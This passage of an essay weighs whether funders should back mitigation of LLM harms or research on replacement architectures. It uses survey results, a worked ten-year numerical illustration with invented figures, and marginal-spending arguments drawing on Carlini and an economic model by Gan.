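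The most recent AI Impacts survey has other weaknesses as a guide to opinion in late 2026. Portfolio reports that only 10% of the researchers invited responded, that people at the leading companies were probably under-represented, and that the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Evidently, someone can want more safety research without wanting less research on capabilities.

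Many researchers also think AI needs new ideas. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The AAAI survey found similar doubts about scaling. But a breakthrough that leads to AGI wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, so these answers don't settle which research should come first either.

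Carlini doesn't think safety researchers should have to compete with one another. He was discussing present harms and long-term dangers, but the same reasoning applies to mitigation and limits. He would rather recruit people who are making LLMs more capable. About 80% of the papers he looked through from the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling were about improving language models, and between 10% and 20% had something to do with safety, depending on how generously he counted. If a tenth of the researchers working on those improvements moved to research on limits, nobody would have to leave mitigation.

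His count was quick and informal, and he acknowledges that he has a financial interest in the success of LLMs. A funder would also have difficulty carrying out his proposal. A foundation can't reassign a company's engineers, and a public agency usually has a fixed sum to divide, so both still have to choose between mitigation and research on fundamental limits.

### A ten-year illustration

Some invented numbers show why reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose LLMs cause a fixed amount of harm, H, every year for ten years. If nobody does anything, the total is 10H. Mitigation cuts the harm by 30% from the beginning, so it saves

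0.3 × 10H = 3H.

A replacement for LLMs would cut the harm by 90%, but only after it arrived. If it has a probability p of arriving at the end of year t, and otherwise never arrives, its expected saving is

p × 0.9 × (10 − t) × H.

A pessimist who gives the replacement a 20% chance of arriving in year five expects it to prevent 0.2 × 0.9 × 5H = 0.9H of harm. An optimist who gives it a 70% chance of arriving in year three expects it to prevent 0.7 × 0.9 × 7H, or about 4.4H. The pessimist should therefore put mitigation first and the optimist the replacement, even though they agree on how much harm LLMs do and how well each remedy works.

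| What people do | Pessimist's expected saving | Optimist's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation only | 3H | 3H |
| Replacement only | 0.9H | 4.4H |
| Both | 3.6H | 5.9H |

The last row is less than the sum of the other two because mitigation leaves less harm for a replacement to remove. With mitigation in place, the replacement cuts yearly harm from 0.7H to 0.1H, saving 0.6H rather than the 0.9H it would save without mitigation.

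The replacement's arrival date matters as much as its probability of arriving. To prevent as much harm as mitigation over ten years, the replacement alone needs a 48% chance of arriving in year three or a 67% chance of arriving in year five. If it arrives after six years and eight months, it prevents less harm than mitigation even if it is certain to succeed. A longer period helps the replacement, but if its chance of arriving is below one in three, mitigation prevents more harm over any period, because the replacement's 90% reduction multiplied by that chance is less than mitigation's 30%.

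If Carlini is right that most harms would survive a change of architecture, the replacement might cut harm by 30% rather than 90%. It would then save about 1.5H instead of the optimist's 4.4H. That is half of what mitigation saves, so the optimist's conclusion would reverse. But patches may also become less effective as attackers adapt. If mitigation's benefit fell by a fifth each year, it would save only about 1.3H over the decade, which is still more than the pessimist expects from a replacement but far less than the optimist expects.

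The illustration also assumes that harm stays constant. If it grew by 20% a year, perhaps because more people gave agents control of important systems, the later years would count for more. The pessimist would then expect a replacement to prevent 43% as much harm as mitigation, up from 30%. Carlini says he can't tell whether LLMs will soon stop improving or learn to do almost anything, so a funder has good reason to try several growth rates before choosing.

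### Where should the next pound go?

A third position is that funders should compare how much good the next pound would do in each field, instead of ranking the fields. A field can be more valuable in total and still be the worse place for additional money, because its best projects already have funding.

Extending the illustration shows this. Suppose the savings above come from spending £60 million a year on mitigation and £10 million a year on a replacement, roughly the planned budgets of Britain's AISI and its two new laboratories. Suppose also that the share of harm that mitigation removes and the probability that a replacement arrives both grow with the square root of spending, so four times the money doubles each.

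With another £1 million a year, mitigation would cut harm by 30.25% instead of 30%. The same money would raise the pessimist's estimate of the chance of a replacement from 20% to almost 21%. Allowing for the overlap between the two, the pessimist should expect the extra money to prevent about 0.022H of harm if it goes to mitigation and 0.029H if it goes to the replacement. So someone who thinks mitigation is worth more than three times as much in total as research on a replacement should still give the next £1 million to that research.

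Under these assumptions, the next £1 million is better spent on the replacement if its current chance of arriving in year five is above about 16%. For the replacement to be worth more than mitigation in total, that chance had to be 67%. People who disagree strongly about which field matters more could therefore agree on the next grant.

The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. Research on architectures, unlike research on proofs, may need a large sum before it produces anything. If the decisive full-scale experiment costs £100 million, an extra £1 million may achieve nothing unless other funders provide the rest.

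In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same kind of reasoning to a model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. If a regulator wants more safety research, the extra computing power could come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options by how much danger each removes for every unit of service that customers lose.

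The answer depends on how computing power is divided. In Gan's main scenario, it is better to take computing power for safety research from customers if they will receive more than 63.5% of the total once the company has finished its capability research. If they will receive less, capability research should contribute too. The more computing power the regulator has already taken from customers for safety research, the greater the loss from taking another unit. Gan also finds that it is better to do much of the safety research early, because what researchers learn then reduces danger for the rest of the period.

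These results come from a model that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Gan treats safety research as a single activity and doesn't separate patches from work on fundamental limits. The model still gives a reason to avoid permanent rankings, because the better source of computing power can change even when the regulator's aim stays the same.

The best use of the next pound also depends on who is available to do the work. Carlini points out that researchers aren't interchangeable, and that he couldn't do equally good work on every problem. If Goolsbee's argument about scarce scientists applies to theorists, the pound would do more good in mitigation until new theorists finish their training. A funder could check this by asking reviewers from both fields to compare the best applications each field rejected for lack of money. If the rejected projects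 on limits were clearly better, that field should get the next grant, even if it is the less important of the two.
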